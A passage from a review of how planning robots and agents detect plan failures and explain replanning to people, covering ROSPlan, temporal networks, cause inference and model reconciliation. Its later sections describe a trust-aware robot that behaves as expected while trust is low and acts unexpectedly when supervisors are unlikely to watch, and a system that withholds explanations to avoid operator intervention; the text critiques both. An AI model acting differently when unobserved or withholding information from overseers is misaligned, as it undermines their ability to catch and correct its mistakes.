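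These results show that the rule can work if someone supplies sensible costs. *Toward Scalable and Proactive Multi-Agent Teams* objects that defining such a utility function can be a hard problem. STEAM used only rough values (low, medium and high), and its designers set the costs by hand. It also assumed that all team members have the same senses, so anything one can see, those nearby can see too. This assumption is unsafe for people and robots, because a technician standing next to the hospital robot may not know that the tunnel is closed.

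The rule also leaves out the chance that others will find a mistake in the agent's information, a benefit of speaking that the accident to flight 1951 makes clear. It covers the losses that occur when others lack that information, but when the agent may be wrong, the case for speaking is stronger than the rule implies.

Tambe argues that staying silent need not violate a joint commitment, because the theory requires partners to reach mutual belief but not to send any particular message. This is convincing when the others probably know already. But the rule also permits silence when they almost certainly don't know, as long as their not knowing would do little harm. If τ is 90%, and the confusion would waste 1 minute but the interruption would waste 2, the robot doesn't tell the technician. One way to reconcile the rule with the joint commitment is to let the commitment determine what the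 robot must report and use the rule to decide when. The robot could mention the change after the technician finishes the current job, when the interruption would waste almost no time.

### When a reason is worth the delay

STEAM's rule determines whether an agent announces that a plan has ended. Explaining why it ended takes longer and can be a separate decision. In *Explanations for Human-on-the-loop*, Li, Adepu and colleagues (2020) consider software that adapts itself to changing conditions while a human operator supervises and can intervene. An explanation can help the operator judge whether an adaptation is sensible, but it also delays action and may lead the operator to a bad judgement. The paper describes explanations by their content, effect and cost, and uses a model of outcomes and their probabilities to determine when explaining would improve the overall result.

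Li, Cámara and colleagues (2020), in *Reasoning about When to Provide Explanation for Human-in-the-loop Self-Adaptive Systems*, apply a similar approach to a news website that may face a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker floods a site with requests. A human operator may have to make physical changes that the software cannot, and the value of an explanation is how much it improves the operator's ability to make them. Garlan and Schmerl (2020) write in *Model-Based Explanation For Human-in-the-Loop Security*, a report on the same project, that the system can include explanation as a tactic in its response and takes the operator's capability into account.

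Suppose stopping an attack is worth 100 points and the delay from an explanation subtracts 15. If the explanation raises a novice's chance of success from 50% to 80%, it adds 30 points on average and is worth the delay. If it raises an expert's chance from 85% to 90%, it adds only 5, and the system should act without it. The system could still explain itself to the expert after the attack, when delay no longer matters.

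This approach values an explanation only for its effect on the outcome, whereas a partner in a joint commitment is entitled to be told even when the information wouldn't improve the result. The difference matters most when the system predicts that an explanation would lead the operator to intervene wrongly. Under this approach, the system should then withhold the explanation. But the operator is there partly to detect problems the system has missed, and the model behind the system's prediction may contain the very mistake the operator needs to find. A designer can reduce this risk by requiring the system to explain certain changes, such as those that are hard to reverse, regardless of what it predicts.

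The calculation also needs an estimate of how much an explanation changes the operator's chance of making the right decision. Trust ratings don't measure this, and Winikoff's results suggest that an explanation may even lower that chance. Researchers could measure the effect with an experiment like the proposed variation on the firefighting game, in which only some of the robot's refusals have a good reason.

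## Formal methods that find what made the old plan fail

An agent that plans with an explicit model can often get the true reason for a change of plan from the check that made it re-plan. The model lists what each action requires, so a program can compare each new observation with the requirements of the remaining actions.

### How a filter names the trigger

Cashmore, Fox and colleagues (2015), in *ROSPlan*, describe software that connects a planner to a robot. A knowledge base stores what the robot currently believes about its surroundings and changes as sensor data arrive. The software then works as follows:

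1. The planner makes a plan from the current facts and goals.
2. The software collects the preconditions of every action in the plan and keeps the static ones, meaning facts that none of the robot's own actions can change. These facts and the objects they mention make up the filter.
3. It checks every change in the knowledge base against the filter.
4. If a change affects something in the filter, which is called a filter violation, it tests whether the old plan still works.
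5. If the plan no longer works, it cancels the current action and plans again from the updated facts.

This is how the underwater vehicle described by Fox and colleagues can detect soon after 215 seconds that it will be unable to make a move planned for about 401 seconds. The move from waypoint 32 to waypoint 36 requires the two to be connected, so the fact that they are connected is in the filter from the start. When the vehicle finds that there is no connection, that fact disappears from the knowledge base, which violates the filter. The software can then identify both the changed fact and the later action it blocks, about three minutes before the vehicle would have attempted the move.

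An operator might still ask why that move matters. The vehicle was going to inspect two points from waypoint 36, which a program could find by following the plan forward from the blocked move to the actions that depend on it. A more useful message would be that the vehicle has lost its route to two of its inspection points.

The early warning comes from checking the whole remaining plan. The system in *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (2026) checks only the current action. It asks a vision-language model (a model that interprets both images and text) about camera images to check whether each precondition holds and, afterwards, whether the action had its expected effects. This can identify a trigger just as precisely, for example that the robot is not holding the cup it tried to pick up. But with this method, the underwater vehicle would have detected its problem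 at 401 seconds instead of 215.

Other recent systems detect problems earlier, before they cause a failure. The robot in *Scene Graph-Guided Proactive Replanning for Failure-Resilient Embodied Agent* (2025) notices that a pan is dirty and adds a cleaning step before it starts to cook. *ProAct-VLM* (2026) gives the example of a robot carrying a cup to a stand when someone takes the stand away. If the robot checks for problems only after finishing, it may let go of the cup where the stand used to be. Early detection also gives people time to help, perhaps by unlocking a door. However, a robot that changes its plan before anything has visibly gone wrong is harder to understand, so it has more need to explain the change.

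### Why the agent carries on

The same check can answer the question "Why do I not need to replan at this point?" Either the change affected nothing the plan relies on, or it affected something the plan relies on but the plan still passed the test in step 4. *Deciding If, When, and Where to Replan for Robust Manipulation* (2026) adds a third possibility, in which the system works out which actions can safely continue while the planner prepares a correction, then inserts the correction into the rest of the plan. A robot that seems to be ignoring a problem may therefore already be replanning.

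An agent can instead re-plan whenever the world differs from its predictions. Borrajo and Veloso tested a simulated robot that did this, and it needed up to about a hundred times as much computation as one that reacted only to relevant changes. On the largest task that involved surveying people, it ran out of time in two of the three settings.

In the hospital example, the robot's original plan works only if the corridor is unlocked, so the filter includes that fact. The table shows how the filter would handle four discoveries.

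| What the robot discovers | Does it violate the filter? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The corridor is locked | Yes | The robot re-plans and can name the lock and the move it blocks |
| Ice has slowed the outdoor path | No | The robot rightly carries on, as its plan does not use the path |
| Crowds mean the corridor will take 8 minutes | No | The robot carries on, although the lift would take 7 |
| The door won't open, for no visible reason | No | The robot has no changed fact to report |

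The last two rows show that the filter can miss better options, delays and causes that nobody has observed. ROSPlan partly compensates by also considering re-planning when an action reports failure, or when an action or plan goes well over or under its time or energy budget. The filter can also catch some opportunities, because it responds to new objects of relevant types. In trials in a water tank, an underwater vehicle had to find a panel at one of eight possible locations and correct the panel's four valves. Discovering the panel violated the filter, so the vehicle abandoned the rest of its search and made a plan to turn the valves.

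The trials also show that an agent can detect a violation without learning its cause. The vehicle examined the panel after each attempt to turn a valve, and if the valve was still at the wrong angle, it re-planned and tried again. Cashmore and colleagues report that the gripper sometimes missed the valve and sometimes knocked it while the vehicle was backing away, but the angle alone does not show which of these happened.

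### Better options

To detect opportunities, the agent must record what each action is for. Borrajo and Veloso use causal links, which record that one action produces a fact that a later action or the goal needs. In their example with two objects in two rooms, moving to the second room lets the robot prepare the second object, preparing it lets the robot grasp it, and grasping it achieves part of the goal.

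During the task, the robot checks whether any condition the plan was going to achieve later already holds. When another agent hands it the second object, the robot no longer needs to grasp it, so the program deletes that action. The program also deletes preparing the object, which was needed only for the grasp, and the move, which was needed only for those two actions.

Borrajo and Veloso designed this method to save computation, but the deleted links also explain the change. The robot is skipping the second room because it was going there only for an object it already has. Someone waiting in that room would probably want to know only this.

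Deleting unnecessary actions does not always produce the best plan. In one medium-sized version of the task, the robot performed 41 actions with this method and 33 when it re-planned from scratch, although the difference was usually much smaller. The robot can therefore truthfully report that it dropped some unnecessary actions, but not that its new plan is the best one.

The method also checks only the facts that the plan was meant to achieve. Suppose the tunnel reopens while the hospital robot is on its way to the lift. The tunnel would be a minute faster, but the robot's plan never included opening it, so the robot carries on to the lift. Borrajo and Veloso's separate 2021 method deals with opportunities like this, which the robot cannot create itself.

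### Delays

A late action can make a plan fail even if every fact in the filter still holds. Fox and colleagues suggest using simple temporal networks, which represent a plan as a set of time points with minimum and maximum gaps between them. Suppose the hospital robot must deliver and unload the sample within 12 minutes of setting off. The lift route takes 7 minutes and unloading takes 2, so the robot has 3 minutes to spare.

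Now suppose a queue for the lift adds 4 minutes. Let d be the time the robot departs, a the time it arrives and u the time it finishes unloading. The network contains three limits:

- a − d ≥ 11
- u − a ≥ 2
- u − d ≤ 12

Adding the first two gives u − d ≥ 13, which contradicts the third. The contradiction shows which delay broke which deadline, and by how much. If the queue took only 2 minutes, the total would be 11 minutes and the plan would still work. The robot could then explain that it is keeping its plan because it has a minute to spare.

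In a large plan, the contradiction may involve a long chain of limits. Fox and colleagues warn that proving a set of limits inconsistent does not explain why they are inconsistent, so someone would still have to turn the chain into a reason people can follow.

The agent can also calculate in advance how much delay it can tolerate. *Robustness Envelopes for Temporal Plans* shows how to find the range of durations, or of rates of resource use, within which a plan remains valid. In this example, the lift route can take up to 10 minutes. *Efficient Anytime Computation and Execution of Decoupled Robustness Envelopes for Temporal Plans* (Cashmore, Cimatti and colleagues, 2021) presents a faster approximation. In the paper's case study, it significantly reduced how often the agent re-planned, which would leave the agent fewer changes to explain.

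### Causes that nobody observed

In May 2005, the operators of NASA's Opportunity rover noticed that it was crossing a Martian dune more slowly than expected. They could not see the cause, but concluded that the rover was stuck in loose soil and planned an escape. *DISCOVERHISTORY* (Molineaux, Kuter and Klenk, 2012) presents an algorithm that makes this kind of inference.

The algorithm keeps a history of the agent's observations and actions, along with the events that it assumes took place in between. It looks for inconsistencies, where one entry in the history makes a fact false but the next relevant entry requires it to be true. Suppose a rover tries to drive to the next location. Its model predicts that it will arrive, but the next observation shows that it has not moved. The algorithm can repair the history in three ways:

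- It can add an unseen event that would account for the observation.
- It can remove an event that the model predicted, as long as it finds a condition for that event that did not hold.
- It can assume that a hidden fact was different from the start.

If the algorithm removes the rover's arrival from the history, it has to find what prevented the arrival. One possibility is a sand pit at the starting point. The rover cannot see pits and had assumed there were none, so the algorithm now assumes that a pit was there all along. This makes the history consistent, and the rover can plan to dig itself out.

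Molineaux and colleagues compared an agent that used this algorithm with one that simply re-planned whenever an observation contradicted its predictions. They ran 25 simulated problems with rovers and 25 with satellites, all with hidden hazards. With the rovers, the agent that inferred causes achieved 78.7% of its goals and the other agent achieved 65.3%. With the satellites, the figures were 76.0% and 52.5%. When they removed the hidden hazards from the rover problems, both agents achieved every goal.

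These results show that inferring causes helps an agent plan, but not how often the inferred cause was correct, because the researchers counted only goals. The algorithm selects the explanation that requires the fewest changes to the history, which need not be the most likely one. If the hospital robot cannot open a door, a lock and a broken arm might each explain the failure with a single change, and the algorithm would have no good basis for choosing between them.

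A robot that uses this method should therefore keep what it observed separate from what it inferred. It could report that the door did not open and that it assumes someone has locked it. A nurse who knows that the door is unlocked would then have reason to suspect the robot's arm. If later observations contradict an inference, the robot can withdraw it, and anyone who heard the original reason would need a correction.

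### When the goal changes

An agent can also form a new goal from a cause it has inferred. Dannenhauer, Molineaux and Cox (2019), in *Explanation-based Goal Monitors for Autonomous Agents*, tested this in Minecraft. Their agent is collecting wood when it suddenly loses health. DiscoverHistory generates two possible causes, a skeleton archer or an arrow trap. The agent forms a goal to deal with each, starts on one and monitors the assumption behind each. If it finds no archer, it drops that goal and goes to disarm the trap instead.

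An observer would see the agent stop collecting wood, go hunting, and then give up the hunt. The monitors link each goal to the assumption that prompted it, so the agent could use this record to explain both changes.

The researchers ran 50 problems at each of several difficulty levels, with up to six traps. Without traps, the monitors made almost no difference. With more traps, the agent with monitors harvested more trees than one that inferred a cause but never reconsidered it. With six traps, the agent that never reconsidered its inference did slightly worse than one that ignored the attacks and kept collecting wood.

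People will have more questions if the agent departs from a goal they gave it. *Explaining Rebel Behavior in Goal Reasoning Agents* (Dannenhauer, Floyd and colleagues, 2018) discusses reasons an agent might do this, such as danger, conflicting requests, ethical objections or information the person lacks. In one example, a drone is delivering a package for a distant operator who knows it avoids flying over water. A fire blocks its way, so it turns round and flies around a lake in the other direction. After the delivery, it is low on fuel and returns across the lake.

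The drone's goal never changed, but an operator who could see only its route might think it had stopped to collect and deliver a second package. When an agent can change its own goals, people may suspect that it has done so whenever it behaves oddly, so it should first say whether its goal has changed.

In another version, the drone sees a serious car crash, abandons the delivery and carries the driver to hospital. By then it has too little fuel to deliver the package. A filter could not explain why the drone abandoned the delivery, because the crash did not make the delivery impossible. The operator needs to know that the drone saw the crash and that its designers prioritized saving lives over deliveries. The shortage of fuel explains only why it did not resume the delivery afterwards. Stating the priority tells the operator what the drone is likely to do next time.

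Dannenhauer and colleagues suggest giving such explanations in layers. The agent could first report that it met a problem it could not resolve. If the operator asks for more, it could then name the action that failed and the part of the goal it affected. For this, the agent needs a record that links each new goal to the inferred cause and the original observation. Storing every alternative the agent considered may be impractical on a long mission with thousands of actions, and they leave open how much to store and how much to recompute on request.

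An agent that drops a goal as impossible generally cannot prove that no plan exists. Dannenhauer and colleagues propose that the operator suggest alternatives for the agent to test. If they all fail, the operator has some evidence that the goal is impossible. The paper sets out a research agenda and does not test any of these ideas.

### Putting the reasons into words

A deleted fact such as "connected wp32 wp36" means little to most people. *Plan Verbalisation for Robots Acting in Dynamic Environments* (Gavriilidis, Carreno and colleagues, 2021) describes a system, built on top of ROSPlan, that turns such records into English. In one example, an underwater vehicle springs a leak while turning a valve. A monitoring program deletes the fact that the hardware is stable. The plan requires that fact, so the planner has to include a repair. The system then fills in sentence templates with the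 problem's type, details and severity.

The operator learns that the vehicle has stopped working on the valve because of a high-risk water leak, and then receives an update as each new action starts and finishes. These messages identify the trigger, but they do not make clear that the vehicle must be repaired before it can continue, or that it will return to the valve afterwards. The model and the new plan contain both facts, so one more sentence could include them. Gavriilidis and colleagues kept technical detail to a minimum to avoid overloading operators, but they have not tested the messages on users.

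*Dialogue based Interactive Explanations for Safety Decisions in Human Robot Collaboration* (Xu, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets people ask for more explanation. Its example is a construction robot that carries steel beams and stops or slows down when a safety limit requires it. At each step, the robot records the situation, its action and the active limits. If a forklift blocks its view, for instance, its confidence in what it can see may fall to 0.52, below the minimum of 0.6.

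When a worker asks why the robot slowed down, the robot looks up the limit that was active. When they ask why it didn't carry on, it works out which limit it would have broken. They can also ask what would happen if they did something differently, such as guiding the robot past the forklift by hand. The robot then applies the same safety limits to that situation and reports whether it could proceed. These last answers are especially useful because they tell the worker how to resume the job. Xu and colleagues have demonstrated the system only in a simulated example, without a user study.

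Language models can phrase explanations more flexibly than templates, but they need information about the cause. *Agentic AI for Robot Control* (2026) warns that a language model without explicit feedback from the robot's actions may make up plausible but wrong causes. *Cybo-Waiter* (2026) describes a humanoid robot's control system that provides such feedback. When a step fails, a supervising program sends the planner the exact conditions that were not met and the objects involved. A language model that only has to put that record into words has less opportunity to invent a reason.

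### What the methods guarantee

When a filter or a temporal network identifies a trigger, the old plan relied on a fact or time limit that, according to the agent's model, it can no longer rely on. If nothing else was wrong, restoring that fact or removing the delay would make the old plan work again, so the reason passes Sreedharan and colleagues' suggested test for a sound explanation. DiscoverHistory offers a weaker guarantee. The cause it infers is consistent with the model and the observations, but other causes may be too.

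None of these methods guarantees that the robot's model of the world is true. If a faulty door sensor registered an open corridor as locked, the robot would report that it was locked. The risk is greater when the facts come from a vision-language model. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) describes "hallucinated certainty", where such a model's initial confidence wavers as the robot gets closer. The paper's system therefore works with probabilities. It re-plans if the plan's chance of success seems to have fallen below a threshold, if the next action looks unsafe, or if it reaches the end of the plan without achieving the goal.

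In a system like this, there may be no single changed fact to report. If the hospital robot was 95% sure that the corridor was open and is now only 60% sure, it should explain that it has become less certain, because reporting that the corridor is locked would misrepresent what it knows.

A true reason may still not be enough for the person who hears it. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear definition of a good explanation, and a filter contains no information about what the person already knows. A technician who locked the corridor already knows why the robot can't use it. Explaining why the robot took the lift rather than the tunnel requires comparing the new plan with the alternatives.

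## Formal methods that compare the two plans and correct the person's beliefs

An agent has less to explain if it changes less of its plan, so some planning methods are designed to keep as much of the old plan as possible. Others allow the change and then compare the two plans, or identify which of the person's beliefs make the new plan look wrong.

### Keeping more of the old plan

Plan distance is the number of actions removed from the old plan plus the number added in the new one. If the hospital robot replaces "take the corridor" with "take the lift" and keeps every other action, the distance is 2. Talamadupula and colleagues trace this measure to a 2006 paper by Fox, Gerevini and others, who argued that stability is the main reason to treat re-planning as a separate problem.

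Talamadupula and colleagues also use a simpler measure that counts only the removed actions, because other agents may have relied on them. But added actions can disturb people too, for example if the robot now occupies a lift that a porter needs.

A new plan can resemble the old one and still break the agent's commitments. To test this, Talamadupula and colleagues used the same planner to re-plan in three ways: restarting from scratch, keeping as many of the old actions as possible, and preserving the results that others rely on. They used 48 simulated warehouse problems in which packages fell off vehicles and vehicles broke down. None of the three methods was a good substitute for another. Restarting was faster by orders of magnitude. The method designed to keep old actions kept the most, but it took the longest and generally broke the most commitments.

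The hospital robot can illustrate that last result. Suppose its original plan ends with handing the sample to a waiting technician. A new plan that leaves the sample in the laboratory fridge instead has a distance of 2 from the original, while one that reroutes half the journey but keeps the handover might have a distance of 10. The first new plan is more similar to the original but breaks the original's only commitment. Talamadupula and colleagues add that an action the agent keeps may no longer fulfil its commitment, because the world has changed.

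Planning from scratch can also change much of a plan that still works. *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of revising a travel itinerary that a customer has already accepted, after a flight is cancelled, an attraction closes or a hotel becomes unavailable. In LLM–Z3, a language model extracts the customer's requirements and a constraint solver finds a new itinerary, without trying to keep the old one. IPyHOPPER replaces a part of the plan that contains the failed action, and replaces a larger part if that doesn't work. iTIMO uses a language model to add, replace or delete individual items.

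The table gives the results with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the language model (IPyHOPPER does not use one). With one disruption, recognising that no valid itinerary exists also counts as a success. The other columns cover only successful repairs.

| Method | Success, one disruption | Changes | Itinerary kept | Success, two or three at once | Changes | Itinerary kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM–Z3 (plans afresh) | 97.0% | 6.6 | 65% | 93.0% | 9.1 | 57% |
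| IPyHOPPER (repairs) | 96.8% | 1.0 | 93% | 89.0% | 2.2 | 87% |
| iTIMO (edits) | 87.8% | 1.0 | 93% | 67.0% | 2.1 | 86% |

After a single disruption, repair succeeded almost exactly as often as planning afresh and made one change instead of six or seven. The difference in the number of changes was just as large among the cases that both methods solved. Planning afresh did better when several things went wrong at once, partly because IPyHOPPER hit its five-minute time limit in 12 of those 200 cases. The methods also differed in their time limits and in the options they could consider, so Yuan and colleagues do not attribute the results solely to the choice between repairing a plan and planning afresh.

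The extra changes are awkward to explain. If a traveller asks why a closed museum led to a different hotel, the true answer may be that the solver replanned without trying to keep the original hotel. If that hotel still fitted the trip, blaming the museum closure would be a plausible but unfaithful explanation.

### Forcing the old choice back in

Someone who preferred the old plan may want to know what would have happened if the agent had kept to it. Cashmore, Collins and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service*, propose finding out by making the planner try. Their system works as follows:

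1. It turns the person's question into a constraint, such as "use the corridor".
2. It adds the constraint to the agent's model and runs the agent's own planner again.
3. It checks that the resulting plan is valid in the original model.
4. It lists the actions that stayed the same, those removed and those added, along with the difference in cost.

The system uses the agent's own planner and model because people in safety-critical work may not accept an explanation that comes from any other.

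The paper's example is a warehouse where two robots, Tom and Jerry, move pallets between shelves. In the best plan, which takes 20.0 units of time, Tom drives away from a shelf that still has a pallet on it, and Jerry collects the pallet later. A user asks why Tom doesn't pick it up. The planner responds with a plan in which Tom lifts the pallet, puts it straight back down and leaves, which takes 23.5 units. The user then asks for Tom to deliver the pallet. The resulting plan keeps nine of the original 13 actions, replaces the other four and takes 21.5 units, so the user's idea would work but would be slightly slower.

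The comparison does not show why it would be slower. A robot must scan a shelf before a pallet can be stored there, and it cannot scan while carrying one. So Tom goes to the shelf without the pallet, scans it, then goes back for the pallet and brings it to the shelf. These trips appear in the plan, but the user has to work out the reason for them. Cashmore and colleagues acknowledge that their lists do not show how one action makes another possible.

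Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, studied what people ask about plans and how to turn their questions into constraints. Fifteen people asked 168 questions about three videos of plans. Of these, 157 were "why" questions, and 151 fitted one of seven patterns, such as "Why is action A used in this state, rather than action B?" The most common pattern, with 75 questions, asked why the plan included an action, and the only alternative it implied was leaving that action out. When an agent changes its plan during a task, the old plan can provide a more specific alternative.

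Krarup and colleagues force an action into a plan by adding to the model a fact that only this action can make true, such as "the robot has used the corridor". They then add the fact to the goal, so any valid plan must include the action.

The planner may still include the action pointlessly, as it did when Tom moved the pallet. In a similar warehouse problem, a user asks why Tom doesn't prepare shelf 4. The planner sends Tom to prepare the shelf but never uses it, and the new plan finishes 3 units later than the original. A stricter version of the constraint requires at least one goal to depend on the action. The resulting plan finishes 9 units later than the original, but Tom only puts a pallet down on shelf 4 and picks it up again. The user now has two different estimates of the delay, and neither comes from a plan that makes sensible use of the shelf.

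Krarup and colleagues expect people to keep adding constraints until they find a plan they like. A person may accept the original plan, choose one of the alternatives or reject them all, and the system cannot determine which.

In the hospital, forcing the robot onto the icy outdoor path would replace one action and add 5 minutes, since the path takes 12 minutes and the lift takes 7. Forcing it through the locked corridor would produce no plan to compare, so the robot would have to rely on the check that identified the lock. The method is more useful when the old plan still works. If the corridor were crowded instead of locked and took 8 minutes, the comparison would show that switching to the lift saves one minute.

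### The fewest facts that make the plan look right

These comparisons all use the agent's model, so they may leave the person's mistaken beliefs untouched. Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2021), in *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, start from those beliefs instead. Let π be the agent's plan, R the agent's model and H the person's model. An explanation is a set of corrections E such that:

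- π is a cheapest plan in R.
- π is also a cheapest plan in H once the person accepts E.

A correction can add a fact, remove a false belief or change the cost of an action. It must agree with the agent's model, so the agent can't lie for convenience, but the correction can still be false if the model is wrong. Sreedharan and colleagues call an explanation complete if it makes the plan optimal in the person's updated model. The goal of model reconciliation is usually to find the smallest complete explanation.

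Suppose a technician waiting in the laboratory knows how long each route normally takes but has not heard about the lock, the closed tunnel or the ice. The table shows how many minutes the technician would expect each route to take after each possible explanation.

| What the robot tells the technician | Corridor | Tunnel | Lift | Path | Quickest route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 6 | 7 | 9 | Corridor |
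| The corridor is locked | – | 6 | 7 | 9 | Tunnel |
| The tunnel is closed | 4 | – | 7 | 9 | Corridor |
| The path is icy | 4 | 6 | 7 | 12 | Corridor |
| The corridor is locked and the path is icy | – | 6 | 7 | 12 | Tunnel |
| The corridor is locked and the tunnel is closed | – | – | 7 | 9 | Lift |

If the robot says only that the corridor is locked, the 6-minute tunnel still seems better to the person than the 7-minute lift. The smallest complete explanation is that the corridor is locked and the tunnel is closed. The robot doesn't need to mention the ice, because the path is slower than the lift even without it. Someone standing at the locked door already knows about the corridor, so the robot would need to tell them only about the tunnel.

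The calculation also shows a weakness of plan distance. The distance is 2 whether the tunnel, the lift or the path replaces the corridor, but the three changes need different amounts of explanation. If the tunnel had been open, the lock alone would have justified taking it. The lift takes two facts to justify, and the path would take at least three, because the technician would also have to learn what was wrong with the lift.

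Simpler methods can include unnecessary differences or omit the ones that matter. The robot could report every difference between the two models, which here would add the ice to the explanation. If it reported only differences that concern the actions in its plan, it would have nothing to report, because it and the technician agree about the lift but disagree about the routes it did not take.

If the technician asks only "Why not the corridor?", the robot can mention just the lock. Sreedharan and colleagues note that an explanation can be shorter when the person names a specific alternative, because the agent no longer has to rule out every other plan.

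### Explanations that later facts undo

A complete explanation can stop working when the person learns something else. Sreedharan and colleagues give the example of a robot called Fetch, which must tuck in its arm and lower its body before it moves, or it may topple over. Its tuck action does both. An observer who knows none of this wonders why the robot tucks, and the explanation only needs to say that the robot cannot move until its arm is tucked in.

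If the observer later learns that the robot must also lower its body, but doesn't know that tucking does this too, they will expect a separate crouching action and the plan will look wrong again. The robot could have avoided this by explaining that it has to be low to move and that tucking lowers it. This explanation takes two facts instead of one, but no further fact about the robot can make the plan look wrong. The longer explanation better suits people who work with a robot every day and will gradually learn the remaining facts about it.

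### The time it takes to find them

To find the smallest complete explanation, the algorithm tries sets of corrections to the person's model, starting with the smallest. After applying each set, it solves the planning problem again to check whether the agent's plan is now the best. The number of possible sets doubles with every additional difference between the models.

In four tests on a standard block-stacking problem, the search took between 2 and 19 seconds when the models differed in three ways. With ten differences, it took between 48 seconds and almost two hours. A technician cannot wait that long for a robot to explain why it just changed its route. Faster computers would help, but not enough, because the search doubles with each added difference. A second method in the same study replaces some of the planning with quicker checks, but in two of 12 test problems it returned three facts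 where a complete explanation needed five.

The search is most worthwhile when few of the differences matter. In problems with planetary rovers, one or two of the ten differences were enough. In delivery problems, the smallest complete explanation contained four or all five of the differences, so the agent could have skipped the search and told the person all of them.

### What people did with these explanations

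Sreedharan and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated search-and-rescue robot in a damaged building. In one study, participants explained a route to a teammate whose map was out of date. The 12 people who could say as much as they liked mostly corrected every error on the map. The 10 who had to use as little information as possible mostly gave the smallest complete explanation. So people can find such explanations, but they don't necessarily prefer them when they don't have to be brief.

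In a second study, 27 people received routes from the robot and judged whether each was the shortest or merely workable. They gained 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 for requesting an explanation. Those who requested an explanation were usually right. When the corrections showed only that a route would work, people generally recognised that it might not be the shortest. This is better evidence than a satisfaction rating, because the answers could be wrong. But the analysis covers only people who chose to ask, and everyone could request an explanation, so it does not show how much the explanations improved anyone's judgement.

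Some participants also suggested that a robot doesn't need to explain that a passage marked as blocked is open if the observer has already watched the robot drive through it. For the same reason, an agent that explains a change afterward can sometimes leave out facts that it would have needed to include beforehand.

### Plans that are not the quickest

Model reconciliation can conflict with the aim of keeping more of the old plan, because it assumes that the agent's plan is the best one in the agent's own model, and a repaired plan may not be. Suppose the tunnel reopens while the hospital robot is on its way to the lift, where a porter is waiting to help. The robot still takes the lift to keep its appointment, although the tunnel would now be a minute faster. Correcting a person's beliefs about the routes cannot show that the lift is quickest, because the tunnel is faster.

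The solution is to change how the robot measures a plan's quality. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that their algorithms also work with other measures, such as a plan's similarity to another plan. If the robot treats a broken appointment as equivalent to 5 lost minutes, the tunnel counts as 11 minutes and the lift as 7. The explanation must then include the appointment and the weight the robot gives it, or the technician will conclude that the robot has miscalculated.

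### Doing what the person expects

An agent can avoid some explanations by choosing the plan that the person already expects. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, describe this as giving up the best plan in the agent's model for one that is close to the best in the person's model. Such a plan may be inefficient or impossible. In the hospital example, the technician first expects the robot to take the corridor and, after hearing about the lock, expects it to take the tunnel, but the robot can take neither.

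Suppose instead that the tunnel is open but building work has lengthened the trip through it from 6 minutes to 10. The robot can take the tunnel, as the technician expects, or take the 7-minute lift and explain why. If the explanation takes 1 minute of the technician's time, the lift's total is 8 minutes, so the robot should take the lift. If the technician is doing delicate work and would lose 5 minutes to an interruption, the total rises to 12, and the robot should take the tunnel.

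An agent can also compromise by choosing a somewhat unusual plan and giving an explanation that removes only part of the surprise. *Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi, Verma and colleagues, 2023) describes one way to do this, which is to minimise a weighted sum of the cost of the plan, the cost of the explanation and the remaining gap between the plan and what the person expects. The result depends heavily on the weights, which someone has to choose.

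An agent that does what people expect leaves their mistaken beliefs uncorrected. A technician who sees the robot take the tunnel will still believe that the tunnel takes 6 minutes, and may send the next urgent sample that way.

It doesn't prevent every question either. In the search-and-rescue study, participants asked for explanations in about a third of the cases where the robot's route was the best one on their own map. They also did not ask in about 40% of the cases where their map contained a better route. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this partly to the scoring, which encouraged caution, and partly to people being imperfect planners. An agent that calculates the best plan in a person's model may therefore misjudge what will surprise them.

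### Letting trust decide

Zahedi and colleagues let the choice depend on how much a supervisor trusts the robot. They assume that a trusting supervisor watches less often, so the robot can follow its own best plan with less risk that someone will stop it. Let w be the probability that the supervisor is watching, and s the probability that a supervisor who sees an unexpected plan keeps the same level of trust. After an unexpected plan:

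- Trust rises with probability 1 − w, because the supervisor sees only that the robot finished the job.
- Trust stays the same with probability w × s.
- Trust falls with probability w × (1 − s).

An expected plan always raises trust, unless trust is already at its highest level. The robot therefore tends to behave as expected while trust is low and to choose the more efficient plan later. In the tested version, the robot chose the expected plan at the lower two of four trust levels and its own best plan at the upper two.

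The researchers recruited 79 people to supervise a simulated robot for ten rounds. In each round, participants could watch the robot or label images for extra points. The combined total of the robot's action costs and the time people spent watching was lower when the robot took trust into account than when it always did what people expected. By the last round, average trust on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.74 with the trust-based policy, 0.55 when the robot chose at random and 0.39 when it always used its own best plan.

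The robot makes these savings by acting unexpectedly when nobody is likely to be watching. The supervisor trusts the robot after watching it do familiar things, which is poor evidence about the unfamiliar plans it will use later. Zahedi and colleagues assume that the robot's model is correct, in which case the lack of supervision does no harm. They acknowledge that the model may be wrong, and suggest adding a penalty for unobserved failures so that the robot does not seek complete trust. But if the robot does not detect a mistake in its model, as the autothrottle on flight 1951 did not, it may set that penalty far too low.

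The study also excluded participants who watched the robot in three rounds or fewer, because they had seen too little of its behaviour. These may have been the people most inclined to leave the robot alone. The policy does not meet the needs of a partner who is entitled to hear about a change whether or not they were watching.

### When the agent doesn't know what the person believes

The most serious objection to model reconciliation is that the agent rarely has the person's model. In search and rescue, the robot and its human teammates may start with the same building plan, so the robot can make a good first guess at their model. A hospital robot has no such record of what each technician knows.

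If the robot is unsure whether the technician knows about the lock and the tunnel, there are four possible models of the technician's beliefs, and mentioning both facts works for all of them. With k uncertain facts there are 2^k models, so checking each one soon becomes impractical. Sreedharan and colleagues check only the most permissive model, where every uncertain route is open, and the most restrictive, where every uncertain route is closed. If the robot's plan is the best in the permissive model and still works in the restrictive one, it is the best in all the models in between. With 16 possible models, this took 292 seconds, compared with 936 for handling each model separately.

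The same method can produce one explanation for several people who believe different things, but some of them will hear facts they already know. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that this redundant information can be annoying and may reduce trust.

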